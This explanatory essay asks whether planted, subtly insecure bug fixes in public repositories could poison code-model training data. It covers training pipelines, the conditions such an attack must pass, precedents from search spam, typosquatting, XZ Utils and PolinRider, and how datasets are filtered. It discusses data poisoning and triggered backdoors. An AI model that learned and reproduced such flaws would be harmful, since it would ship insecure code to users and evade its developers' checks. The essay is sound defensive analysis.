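# Could planted bug fixes make future code models write insecure code?

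## How bug fixes become training data for code models

A code model is a language model trained to write, complete or repair software, either on its own or as an agent that edits files and runs commands. Companies and universities train these models on large amounts of existing code, much of it public, including bug fixes that programmers have made to their own and each other's work. Strangers can propose fixes to a public project, so an attacker could publish fixes that look right but are subtly insecure, hoping that later models learn the flaw and repeat it. Would this attack work, and would anyone notice?

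Provisionally, planted bug fixes could enter a code model's training data, but it is uncertain whether they would make the model write insecure code. Model developers train on millions of public bug fixes. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers made code models suggest insecure code by tampering with training data. There is much less evidence on whether a fix planted in a public project would still affect the code a finished model writes after sorting, further training and human checks.

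### What a bug fix leaves behind

A program is a set of text files with instructions for a computer. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, along with the revision history of each file. In its glossary, GitHub, the largest public host of such projects, compares a repository to a project's folder. Each recorded change is a commit, stored with its author, its date and usually a short message describing the change. The lines that a change removes and adds make up the patch, also called a diff.

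Suppose a calendar program crashes every 29 February. A user reports the problem in an issue, a public note attached to the project. A volunteer copies the repository, changes two lines, writes "Handle leap years" as the commit message and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the original. The maintainers, who manage the project, can comment on the proposal, ask for changes or refuse it. If they accept it, they merge the two lines into the program.

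By then the public record contains a plain-language description of the problem, the code before the change, the change itself, perhaps a discussion, and a sign that somebody responsible accepted the result. Model developers collect all of these.

### When models see the fixes

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from an institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a typical sequence of training stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The largest of the six was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, here about 1.9 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning,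 in which the model imitates demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the outcomes, and training reinforces the successful attempts.

Bug fixes can enter at any of these points, and in post-training they can also supply the tasks and the tests used to score the model's solutions. In the most detailed published training recipes, though, most fixes appear late in pretraining or in mid-training, as text for the model to predict.

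*Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) gives one of the clearest accounts of the format. The team, at the Chinese company ByteDance, gathered 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories that met thresholds for popularity and activity. After removing duplicates and processing the rest, it had about 100 billion tokens of commit data. Its code corpus totalled some 6 trillion tokens. The team used the commits in what it calls continued pretraining, the last trillion tokens of the run.

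Each commit became a prediction task. The model receives the commit message, the project's README file (its introductory page), a list of the project's directories, and the five existing files that a text search ranks as most relevant. It then has to predict which files the programmer changed and how. In the calendar example, the model would receive "Handle leap years" along with this information about the project, and would have to produce the name of the right file and the two new lines.

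Training compares the model's prediction with the recorded change and adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded change a little more probable next time. In symbols, it raises P(*p* | *m*, *c*), the model's probability for the recorded change *p* given the message *m* and the context *c*. Training raises this probability whether or not *p* is correct or safe. This step treats the recorded change as the right answer, so any judgement about its quality has to come from the people who merged it, the filters that selected it, or later training.

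Some training sets don't identify bug fixes as fixes. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) sorts code training sets into three kinds. Snapshot corpora hold only the latest version of each project, so a corrected line looks like any other code. Full-file history corpora treat each version of a file as a separate document. Edit corpora present the change itself as the training example, and Seed-Coder's commit data fit that description.

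In a full-file history, a single fix can appear many times because programmers usually change a few lines and leave the rest of the file in place. Chopra found that in the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench, a widely used test of how well models repair real bugs, a merged fix survived in a median of 18 later versions of the files it had changed. Those projects are old and busy, and the count does not account for any removal of near-duplicates. In Chopra's random sample of 306 active repositories, the median file had only 5 versions, so a fix in an ordinary project would leave fewer copies.

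### From CommitPack to current models

Training on commits predates Seed-Coder by some years. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) compiled CommitPack, 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. They kept only commits that changed a single file, so that each message would closely describe its change. They describe a commit as a code change paired with a human instruction, so existing commits can supply the instruction-and-answer examples that fine-tuning needs.

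The researchers filtered CommitPack down to a 2-gigabyte subset whose commit messages read like commands. They used GPT-4 to sort the Python part by type of task, and it labelled around 20% as bug fixes. They then fine-tuned StarCoder, an open model with 16 billion parameters, on 5,000 samples from the subset mixed with written dialogues. To test repair, they inserted a bug by hand into each of a set of short functions in six languages. StarCoder repaired an average of 13.4% of the functions across the languages on the first attempt before fine-tuning, and 27.0% after. Fine-tuning on the dialogues alone gave a significantly lower repair score than fine-tuning on the mixture.

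Muennighoff and colleagues credit the gain to the commit data, and think it probably came from the bug fixes. They also suggest that the commits taught the model to make small, targeted changes, whereas other models tended to rewrite or repeat the whole function. Both explanations are plausible, but the data included commits of every kind, so the result does not show how much the bug fixes contributed. It does show that a few thousand examples in this format can visibly change how a model edits code, at least for models of that generation.

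CommitPack is still in use. *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a study of models that predict a programmer's next edit, lists an 87-billion-token subset of it as training data. A fix in a data set can therefore be used to train models years after it was written, whatever has happened to the project since.

Newer recipes use more of the record around each code change. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes joining project files, commit diffs, issues and pull requests into single training sequences, with about 10 million issue and pull request pairs and roughly 160 billion tokens. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) collected 12.1 million merged pull requests, which made up 40.8% of the material in a mid-training stage of up to 500 billion tokens. The model reads the project's details, the date, the file listing and the surrounding code,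 then reconstructs the contributor's change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also traces all of its software-engineering data to real GitHub repositories and draws on their issues, pull requests and commit histories.

Some model developers edit pull request records before training on them. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a second language model can summarize each pull request and rephrase its commit messages to make them more readable. The trained model then learns partly from another model's description of what the contributor did.

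These examples all come from developers who publish their methods. The Seed-Coder team says that the developers of the leading proprietary models have disclosed very little about their training data, and Singhal and colleagues make a similar complaint about mid-training across the field. Companies that sell closed models very probably use public fixes too, since the practice is well known, but they haven't disclosed how many they use or in what form.

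### Why a fix might teach more than an ordinary file

An ordinary source file shows a model what code looks like, but it rarely records what problem the programmer was solving or which alternatives were rejected. A bug fix does record this. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build their method on this difference in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*. They argue that pull requests pair human intent with accepted code changes, and so show a model both where to edit and how.

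Fixes also resemble the work people later give a code model, such as when a user hands an agent a bug report and a repository and asks for a patch. Zhu and colleagues added the text of the linked issue to each pull request to make the resemblance closer, since a real request normally starts from a bug report and not from a programmer's summary of the solution. A model that has learned to answer a certain kind of complaint with a certain kind of change would make that change when a user reports such a complaint. An insecure fix in the training data would be paired with a bug report in the same way as a sound one, and would appear equally approved.

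That is a reason for concern, but none of these studies tested it by comparing what a model learned from an insecure fix with what it learned from an equally insecure ordinary file. The evidence that fixes are unusually instructive, even for honest purposes, is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2 million pull requests and gained 12.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, but that gain includes the effect of a second round of training on repair tasks. Singhal and colleagues ran a more telling comparison, in which models with and without mid-training went through identical fine-tuning. Mid-training on natural software data alone, including pull requests, raised the score on the same benchmark from 59.7% to 60.5%. Adding recordings of AI agents at work raised it to 63.5%.

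The small gain is not conclusive, because a benchmark score is a poor measure of which habits a model has picked up. But it is a reason not to assume that a model learns from every public fix.

### What a planted fix is, and what it might be for

A planted fix is a deliberately insecure change that is published as a bug fix and meant to end up in training data. For example, a change might stop a program from crashing but also remove a check that kept strangers from reading other people's records. The project's tests may well pass, because tests usually cover what a program should do and less often what it should prevent. The commit message can accurately describe the crash fix without mentioning the removed check.

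Honest programmers also write insecure fixes by accident, and their patch could match a planted one line for line. A model would learn the same thing from both, because the text doesn't show the programmer's intent. Anyone searching the data for planted fixes by looking for insecure ones will mostly find accidents.

Adding or altering training data in order to change how the trained model behaves is data poisoning. People who do it to a code model may want quite different things:

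- To degrade the model generally, so that it writes worse code across the board. This would probably show up in the tests that developers run during training.
- To make the model insecure in one kind of task, for instance whenever it writes code that handles passwords, while it works normally elsewhere. Ordinary tests of coding skill could miss this. A security test of that particular task should find it.
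- To plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular cue, the trigger. A tester who does not know the cue may see a model that behaves well every time.

Planted fixes fit the middle aim most naturally, because a fix already pairs a kind of problem with a kind of solution. Much of the experimental literature studies backdoors instead, and results about one aim do not necessarily apply to another.

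Poisoning also differs from misleading a model through the text it reads while working. Munir and colleagues studied the second kind of attack. They placed insecure instructions in code comments that a model could see while completing a program, and did not change its training data or parameters. They describe poisoning as acting through what the model has learned. An instruction in a comment affects only models that read it, and deleting it ends the problem. A poisoned model would keep the flaw even after everyone had deleted the planted text, and would bring it to projects that never contained that text. If an agent writes bad code after opening a misleading file, that is therefore not evidence that anyone has poisoned its training.

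### The conditions a planted fix would have to meet

For a planted fix to end as insecure code in somebody's software, seven things have to happen.

- Published: the adversary gets the change into a public repository, either by persuading the maintainers of an existing project to merge it or by putting it in a project of the adversary's own.
- Collected: a model developer gathers data from that repository after the change appears.
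- Kept: the change passes the developer's filters for quality, licence, duplication and whatever else the developer checks.
- Learned: the model picks up the insecure pattern, although the same data hold many sound examples of similar code.
- Retained: the pattern outlasts later training, including training that rewards code for passing tests.
- Reproduced: the model writes the flaw in answer to an ordinary request from a user who wants working software.
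- Missed in review: neither the user nor any automatic check catches it before the code goes into service.

A fix that fails at any step is stopped, so its chance of getting through them all is the product of its chances at each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. For illustration, if a fix had a 50% chance at each of seven steps, one in 128 would get through. But this calculation treats fixes one at a time, whereas a model learns from all its data together, so several fixes with the same flaw could have an effect that none would have alone. The steps are also connected, since a change subtle enough to get past a maintainer may get past a filter and a user for the same reason.

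Human review happens twice, first when maintainers look at the original fix and again, possibly years later, when someone looks at the model's code. The second review may be weaker. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a style of work in which developers judge AI-written code by running it and watching the outcome, without reading it line by line. A developer working this way would not notice a missing access check, because it doesn't change the outcome they see.

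## Precedents in search spam, package registries and open-source projects

Like model developers, search engines, package registries and open-source projects take in more work by strangers than anyone can read closely, and attackers have been exploiting them for more than twenty years. The history of these attacks shows how long bad material survived, who found it and what stopped it. Nearly all of the attackers wanted visitors, passwords or money. Poison Fountain, a 2026 project that openly aims to corrupt AI training data, is an exception. Researchers also suspect that one campaign of an older kind, run by a Russian propaganda network, was trying to influence what language models learn.

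### Links, comments and cheap articles

Google's original ranking method, which its founders described in 1998, treated a link from one page to another as a vote and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. Site owners soon began creating links to raise their own rankings. Some built link farms, groups of sites that existed mainly to link to one another and to paying customers. Others wrote programs that posted links in blog comments, because a link from a respected blog helped the linked page rank higher.

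In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the American retailer J.C. Penney had come first in Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, including the Christmas season. More than 2,000 pages linked to the retailer's website, many of them on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. The company denied ordering the links. Google acted after the newspaper asked about them, and within about two hours J.C. Penney fell from first place to 71st in results for one kind of suitcase.

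In January 2005, the large search engines agreed on a marker that blog software could attach to links in comments so that spam links would get no credit in search rankings. This removed most of the reward for spamming blogs that used the marker, but spammers kept posting because it took almost no effort and many blogs did not use the marker.

Content farms drew search traffic without false links by paying writers small sums for articles on whatever people were typing into search engines. The largest, Demand Media, was producing about 4,000 articles and videos a day by 2009. The articles were real but had little substance. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to favour pages it judged to be of higher quality, an update later known as Panda. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. In April 2012 another update, Penguin, demoted sites with manufactured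 links. Neither update ended the problem, and in March 2024 Google was still writing new rules against pages that people or programs produce in bulk to win rankings.

Search spam methods lasted for years and lost much of their value only when search engines changed how they ranked pages. Model developers can similarly change which repositories and commits they train on, but they can't repair past mistakes as quickly. A search engine keeps its ranking separate from the pages it has stored, so its operator can discount a worthless link and recalculate. A poisoned model would keep the flaw at least until someone trained it further or replaced it.

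### Chatbots that look things up

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his own website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He had made it all up, including a South Dakota championship in which he ranked himself first. Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the article's claims. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not present them as fact. Some of the answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

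The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced part of this account under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The title is misleading because the chatbots had looked the page up while answering. Developers do not train and release a new model within a day of a web page appearing, and nothing suggests that Germain changed any model's parameters.

His stunt is therefore closer to search spam than to data poisoning. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* makes the same comparison and notes that almost nobody had been searching for the topic, so one page could easily dominate. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had acted on a tip that people were already doing this all over the internet. Far more has been written about common programming tasks than about competitive eating among journalists,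 and a model learns those tasks from a great many examples.

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that the network was publishing more than 3 million articles a year, and suggested that they might be intended for the programs that collect text for language models. The group called this "LLM grooming". It inferred the aim from the volume of articles and the small number of human readers, since the network's operators had not announced it.

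In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the conclusion many people drew, that the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* they put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. These references appeared mostly when a question matched a claim that few reliable outlets had covered. The researchers attributed them to this lack of coverage and saw little sign of successful manipulation.

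Some of the gap arises because NewsGuard wrote some of its prompts as someone trying to produce propaganda would, and such prompts draw out more false answers than neutral ones do. Neither test could settle what the models had learned in training, because a chatbot that cites an article has usually just retrieved it through search. To show that the network had influenced training, researchers would need to test the models with search turned off, and ideally compare them with models trained on the same data without the Pravda articles. There are so many Pravda articles that some training sets may well include them, but the published answers are better evidence of weak search results than of poisoned models.

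### Misspelt and invented packages

A package is ready-made code that programmers add to their own projects, and a registry is a public service that distributes packages. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm, and the main one for Python is PyPI. Anyone can open an account and upload a package. Programmers install a package by typing a short command with its name, so a typo can fetch the wrong one. In typosquatting, attackers exploit this by publishing malicious packages under names close to those of popular ones.

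Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, measured how often people install the wrong package by mistake for his bachelor's thesis in 2016. He uploaded just over 200 packages to npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry RubyGems under names that people might type by mistake. The packages did no damage but notified him of each installation. Over several months he recorded about 45,000 installations on more than 17,000 computers. On at least 43.6% of those computers his code ran with administrator rights, which would have let a real attacker take over the machine.

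Criminals soon used the same idea. In July 2017 someone uploaded about 40 packages to npm, including "crossenv", whose name imitated the popular "cross-env". Crossenv copied passwords and other secrets from the programmer's environment and sent them to a server. A user noticed on 1 August, about two weeks after the first upload, and npm removed the packages that day. npm estimated that crossenv had reached at most about 50 real users, since automatic copying services accounted for most of its roughly 700 downloads.

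Other packages lasted much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019. On average they had been available for 209 days before anyone reported them publicly, and 61% relied on typosquatting. Registries have since become faster, with help from security companies that scan new uploads. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and dealt with 92% of them within a day. That time is counted from when PyPI received the report, though, whereas most of the 209 days passed before there was a report.

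A second technique, dependency confusion, works even when nobody mistypes a package name. Companies often write packages for internal use and keep them off the public registries. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that many installation tools would fetch a public package instead of a private one with the same name if the public one had a higher version number. He had learned the names of private packages from files that companies had published by accident, and his harmless test packages ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. The companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards. In December 2022 an attacker used the method against people installing test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The malicious package was available for five days, and people downloaded it more than 2,300 times.

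Language models have since added another source of wrong names, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated a sample of the requests ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably invent fewer names.

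Anyone can register a package name that a chatbot has made up. In late 2023 Bar Lanyado of the company Lasso Security uploaded an empty package under a name that several chatbots had suggested, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The chatbots made this error without anyone poisoning them, and Lanyado could find it by asking them questions. Someone trying to plant an error in a future model can't check for it this way, because the model doesn't exist yet.

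Registries can withdraw a package for everyone at once, which limits the harm from each attack. A training set such as CommitPack is harder to clean because others have already copied it. Scanners can also detect a malicious package by its behaviour, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or reading passwords, but a planted fix may do nothing suspicious when it first appears.

### Insecure changes offered to maintainers

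The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has been the target of deliberately flawed changes at least twice. In November 2003 somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the kernel's source code and added two lines that looked like a routine check on a function's arguments. But one line had a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, so it would have given administrator rights to any program that called the function in a certain way.

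Larry McVoy, whose company ran the server, spotted the change within about a day. An automatic process compared the copy with the main repository, where the new lines had no matching record of approval. This exposed the attack before anyone had to judge the code. If the lines had arrived as an ordinary contribution, a reviewer might have taken them for a mistake. *The Octopus Scanner Malware*, GitHub's account of malware that spread through programmers' projects in 2020, says that a backdoor can be hard to tell from a typing error, and that the circumstances of a commit often reveal more about the intent than the commit does.

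The closest precedent for a planted fix is an experiment from August 2020, in which Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent patches to Linux maintainers under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but would have supplied the missing conditions for a security flaw. The researchers called such patches "hypocrite commits" and described the experiment in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*. They say they told the maintainers about the flaw as soon as one of them approved a patch, supplied a correct version, and let no flawed code into the kernel.

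Their paper argued that the method was practical. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, reached a more reassuring view in May 2021. It identified five patches from two false identities and found that reviewers had rejected or ignored every one that contained a flaw. Five patches are too few for either side to estimate a success rate. The maintainers had also just been embarrassed and had some interest in showing that their review worked.

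The experiment caused a bitter dispute. The maintainers had not agreed to take part and had spent unpaid time on patches written to deceive them. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group submitted a series of poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from anyone at the university and began to undo its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

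During the clean-up, kernel developers reviewed 435 earlier commits from people at the university. They found 349 sound and 39 still in need of correction, and later work had already fixed another 25. The rest were obsolete or fell outside the inquiry. Nobody showed that any of the 39 was meant to do harm. Dozens of faulty changes had entered one of the most closely watched projects in the world, apparently through honest mistakes, and anyone collecting training data would have taken them for accepted work. The affair also made it unlikely that anyone will repeat the experiment on real maintainers without their consent, so there may never be good figures on how often reviewers miss a deliberately flawed fix.

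In the attack on XZ Utils, an adversary contributed to a project for more than two years before planting a backdoor in it. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. In 2022 Jia Tan gained the right to change the project directly. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained the backdoor, which could have let its owner run commands on affected servers over the internet.

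Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should, and looked for the reason. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable versions that companies run. The attack had taken more than two years to prepare, and it was stopped this early only because Freund investigated the delay.

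The XZ Utils backdoor is a limited precedent for poisoning training data, because the project's commits contained very little that could teach a model to write a backdoor. The attacker hid most of the malicious code in binary test files, which are no use for training a model on text. A step needed to activate the code appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository.

A smaller change by the same contributor is more relevant, because it looked helpful but made the program less safe. In November 2021 Jia Tan sent a patch to libarchive, another compression project, that added detail to an error message. It also replaced a function that made text safe to display with one that did not. A maintainer merged it with little discussion, and it stayed in the code for some 28 months, until the XZ discovery prompted people to recheck everything Jia Tan had touched. The weakness was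 minor, and no one has established whether Jia Tan meant it as an attack. But the code was public for longer than the whole period over which many models' training data was collected.

### Stolen accounts and rewritten history

Wu, Lu and Jia Tan all had to persuade somebody. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password doesn't have to, and this happened on a large scale in 2026. In PolinRider, a campaign that security companies attribute to North Korea, attackers infect programmers' computers, partly through fake job interviews that include a coding test. They then use the victims' GitHub accounts to add malware to the victims' repositories. The number of affected repositories has grown all year.

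| Count in 2026 | Repositories | Accounts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 675 | 352 | OpenSourceMalware |
| 11 April | 1,951 | 1,047 | OpenSourceMalware |
| 9 July | 4,367 | 2,152 | OpenSourceMalware |
| Late November | 7,609 | 2,330 | Apiiro |

The first three rows come from OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March*, by the group that discovered the campaign. The last row comes from the security company Apiiro, as reported in ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). The companies may count differently, so the final jump is less certain than the earlier growth. All four figures are minimums. When OpenSourceMalware searched again in July, only 2 of the 2,417 repositories it found had been on its April list, which suggests that each search found only a fraction of the total.

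The campaign also went unnoticed for some time. OpenSourceMalware first reported it in March 2026, but *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites evidence that it may have begun in February 2025. The best-documented single case, an attack on Neutralinojs, took three days to detect. On 2 March 2026, an attacker altered four repositories of Neutralinojs, a tool for building desktop programs, in just over two minutes, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Neutralinojs Compromised In DPRK Attack*. The investigators removed the malware from the main repository, but some of the project's 490 forks, copies made by other users, still contained it.

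PolinRider matters for training data mainly because it falsifies commit history. ThreatRoundup reports that the malware rewrites the victim's existing commits but keeps the author, message and date. In the Neutralinojs case, the altered commits were dated 5 to 35 days before the attack, and investigators at first believed that the attack had taken more than a month. They corrected the timeline with GitHub's logs of who had pushed what to its servers, and when. A data set that stores only the commits would contain the false history under a trusted person's name. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI* therefore advises defenders to rely on activity logs rather than the visible history.

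The same page explains why the malware spread into some package registries and not others. npm and PyPI require the owner to upload each new version with a separate password or key, and the investigators found no sign that the rewritten repositories had led to malicious releases there. The Go and PHP registries take packages straight from the repository, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could publish. The attackers compromised more than 80 Go modules and 10 PHP packages. A training corpus resembles the Go registry because a model developer that copies repositories takes whatever they contain at that moment, without needing the owners' approval.

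On 7 January 2026, someone overwrote code in several repositories of the web publishing system Plone, according to van Rees's *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes* (2026). In May, a campaign called Megalodon put password-stealing code into more than 5,500 repositories through commits that appeared to come from an automatic build program, according to TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack*. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported the largest of these campaigns in November, when attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories. The attackers wanted the credentials that many projects' automated workflows can reach.

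These campaigns leave little doubt that an attacker can get malicious changes into thousands of public repositories, but they don't establish whether a model would learn anything from those changes. The additions are mostly scrambled programs appended to ordinary files, and they are unrelated to any bug. In July, 2,260 of the 2,417 repositories on OpenSourceMalware's new list belonged to individuals, whose projects often fall below the popularity thresholds that some model developers use to select training data.

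### Bought popularity

Popularity can itself be faked. GitHub users can star a repository, much as readers "like" a post, and several businesses sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched five and a half years of public activity for accounts that gave a single star and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of 50 or more accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within the same 30 days. They found 6 million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 repositories that seemed to have run a campaign to collect them.

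The practice grew quickly and peaked in July 2024, when about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had such a campaign behind it. About 84% of the repositories with these campaigns were active for less than ten days, and by January 2025 about 90% had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a comparison group. Judging by their names, most had offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, and the researchers infer that most were set up to spread malware.

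The fake stars also brought little real attention. A 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in its real stars the next month and 0.03% the month after, about a fifth of the increase associated with a 1% rise in real stars. From the third month, the relationship was negative. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars may run worse projects to begin with. Still, only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects in the five programming languages the researchers could check.

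A star count is weak evidence of quality, but it can still help as a filter. Most data collections will miss a repository that vanishes within ten days. The accounts behind the campaigns also rarely opened issues or pull requests or wrote comments, which take more effort to imitate, so a developer that looks at several kinds of activity is more likely to exclude the campaigns' repositories. However, Orchid Files' *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* describes malware repositories that copy a genuine project together with its commits and list of contributors, probably to win trust. The writer thinks the attackers also aim for the top of search results on rarely searched terms, which is a form of search spam. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hundreds of GitHub repos found posing as real software to push malware*, reported a similar campaign in July.

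### How far the comparison holds

These precedents support part of the case for concern, because public repositories do accept bad material, sometimes for months or years, and the people who run them often learn of it from an outsider who happened to look. They are a weaker comparison for the motives someone might have for planting bug fixes to influence future code models.

Search spammers and typosquatters quickly learn whether an attack has worked. A spammer can check a page's ranking every morning, and a malicious package contacts its owner minutes after the first victim installs it. Germain knew within a day that his hot-dog page had worked. This feedback lets attackers drop what fails and repeat what succeeds, which is largely why search spam and typosquatting grew so common. Jia Tan waited more than two years, but could still see the plan advancing as Collin accepted patches, handed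 over access and allowed new releases.

A person who planted a fix for a future model would learn far less about whether the attack worked. The model developer might collect the repository months later or not at all, and often would not disclose which. Training and release would take more months. If the finished model then wrote insecure code, the attacker could seldom tell whether the planted fix was the cause, because models can also learn insecure code from honest programmers' mistakes. Some developers publish their data or models, which would give the attacker some information. But trial and error would still be slow, and criminals who can steal cryptocurrency within a week have little reason to try it.

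The delay also makes the attack harder for defenders to notice. They often stopped the older attacks after seeing a visible effect, such as a shop at the top of too many searches, a package that sent passwords to a strange server, or a slow login. A planted fix harms nobody when it is published, so nobody has cause to complain. Few people probably attempt it because the rewards are low, but the lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody has.

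A government might accept a long wait for an uncertain result, and the XZ Utils attack shows that at least one well-organised group was willing to work for years on a single project. PolinRider, however, suggests that a state-linked group may prefer quicker gains. Its operators, whom investigators link to the North Korean state, have controlled thousands of repositories and could alter old commits under the owners' names. According to ThreatRoundup, they have used this access to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency, and to infect more programmers.

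## Whether a planted fix would reach a training corpus

A planted fix in a public repository may not reach a training corpus, because model developers discard most of the code they collect. They designed their filters mainly to save computing time, avoid legal trouble and raise scores on coding tests. In the best-documented data pipelines, the only step aimed at malicious code is a scan for known malware, which would not detect a subtle flaw in working software.

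### What the collectors pick up

The corpus with the fullest public description is The Stack v2, which the open research project BigCode released in 2024. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), calls it the current industry standard. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built it from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that keeps copies of public source code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They took only the latest archived version of each GitHub project's main branch. A planted fix would be in this part of the corpus, as a few lines of an ordinary file, if the maintainers had merged it and nobody had undone it by the time the archive made its copy.

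The same team separately collected about 300 million pull requests and kept 3.3 million. They dropped requests from automated accounts, requests that maintainers had neither approved nor merged, and requests with very short descriptions. They sampled the rest so that busy projects would not dominate, keeping only about 100 requests from any repository that had more than 1,000. The overall survival rate of 1.1% is a poor estimate of a plausible, merged fix's chances, because an unknown share of the dropped requests were automated or unmerged.

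Later corpora inherit these choices. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) took all its code from The Stack and The Stack v2 and reused the filters from v2. Ant Group, a Chinese company, used the same family of rules for the code model described in *Every Sample Matters* (2025). A file that passes one team's filters may therefore end up in several other teams' training data.

### An older weakness in collection

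Material can also change after somebody has selected it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular datasets, mostly of images with captions. The datasets were lists of web addresses from which each user had to download the pictures. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one could have supplied different pictures to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, a share that had been enough for some attacks in earlier experiments. They bought a few of the domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with, but served no pictures.

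They found a related problem with Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of all its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the program copies an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. Without editing anything, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English-language copy, though they said editing limits and account bans would probably have kept a real attacker below that figure. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired domains in this way, and found none.

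The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The researchers added an option to the most popular download tool to reject images whose hashes don't match. In a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and a strict check would discard them too. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The researchers also told Wikipedia about its weakness and suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for editors' corrections before releasing a copy, but they don't report whether Wikipedia did either.

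The Stack v2 is less exposed to the expired-domain problem because its files come from an archive and have identifiers computed from their contents. A matching identifier shows that a developer has received the file that the collectors listed, but if that file was already insecure when the archive copied it, the identifier will still match.

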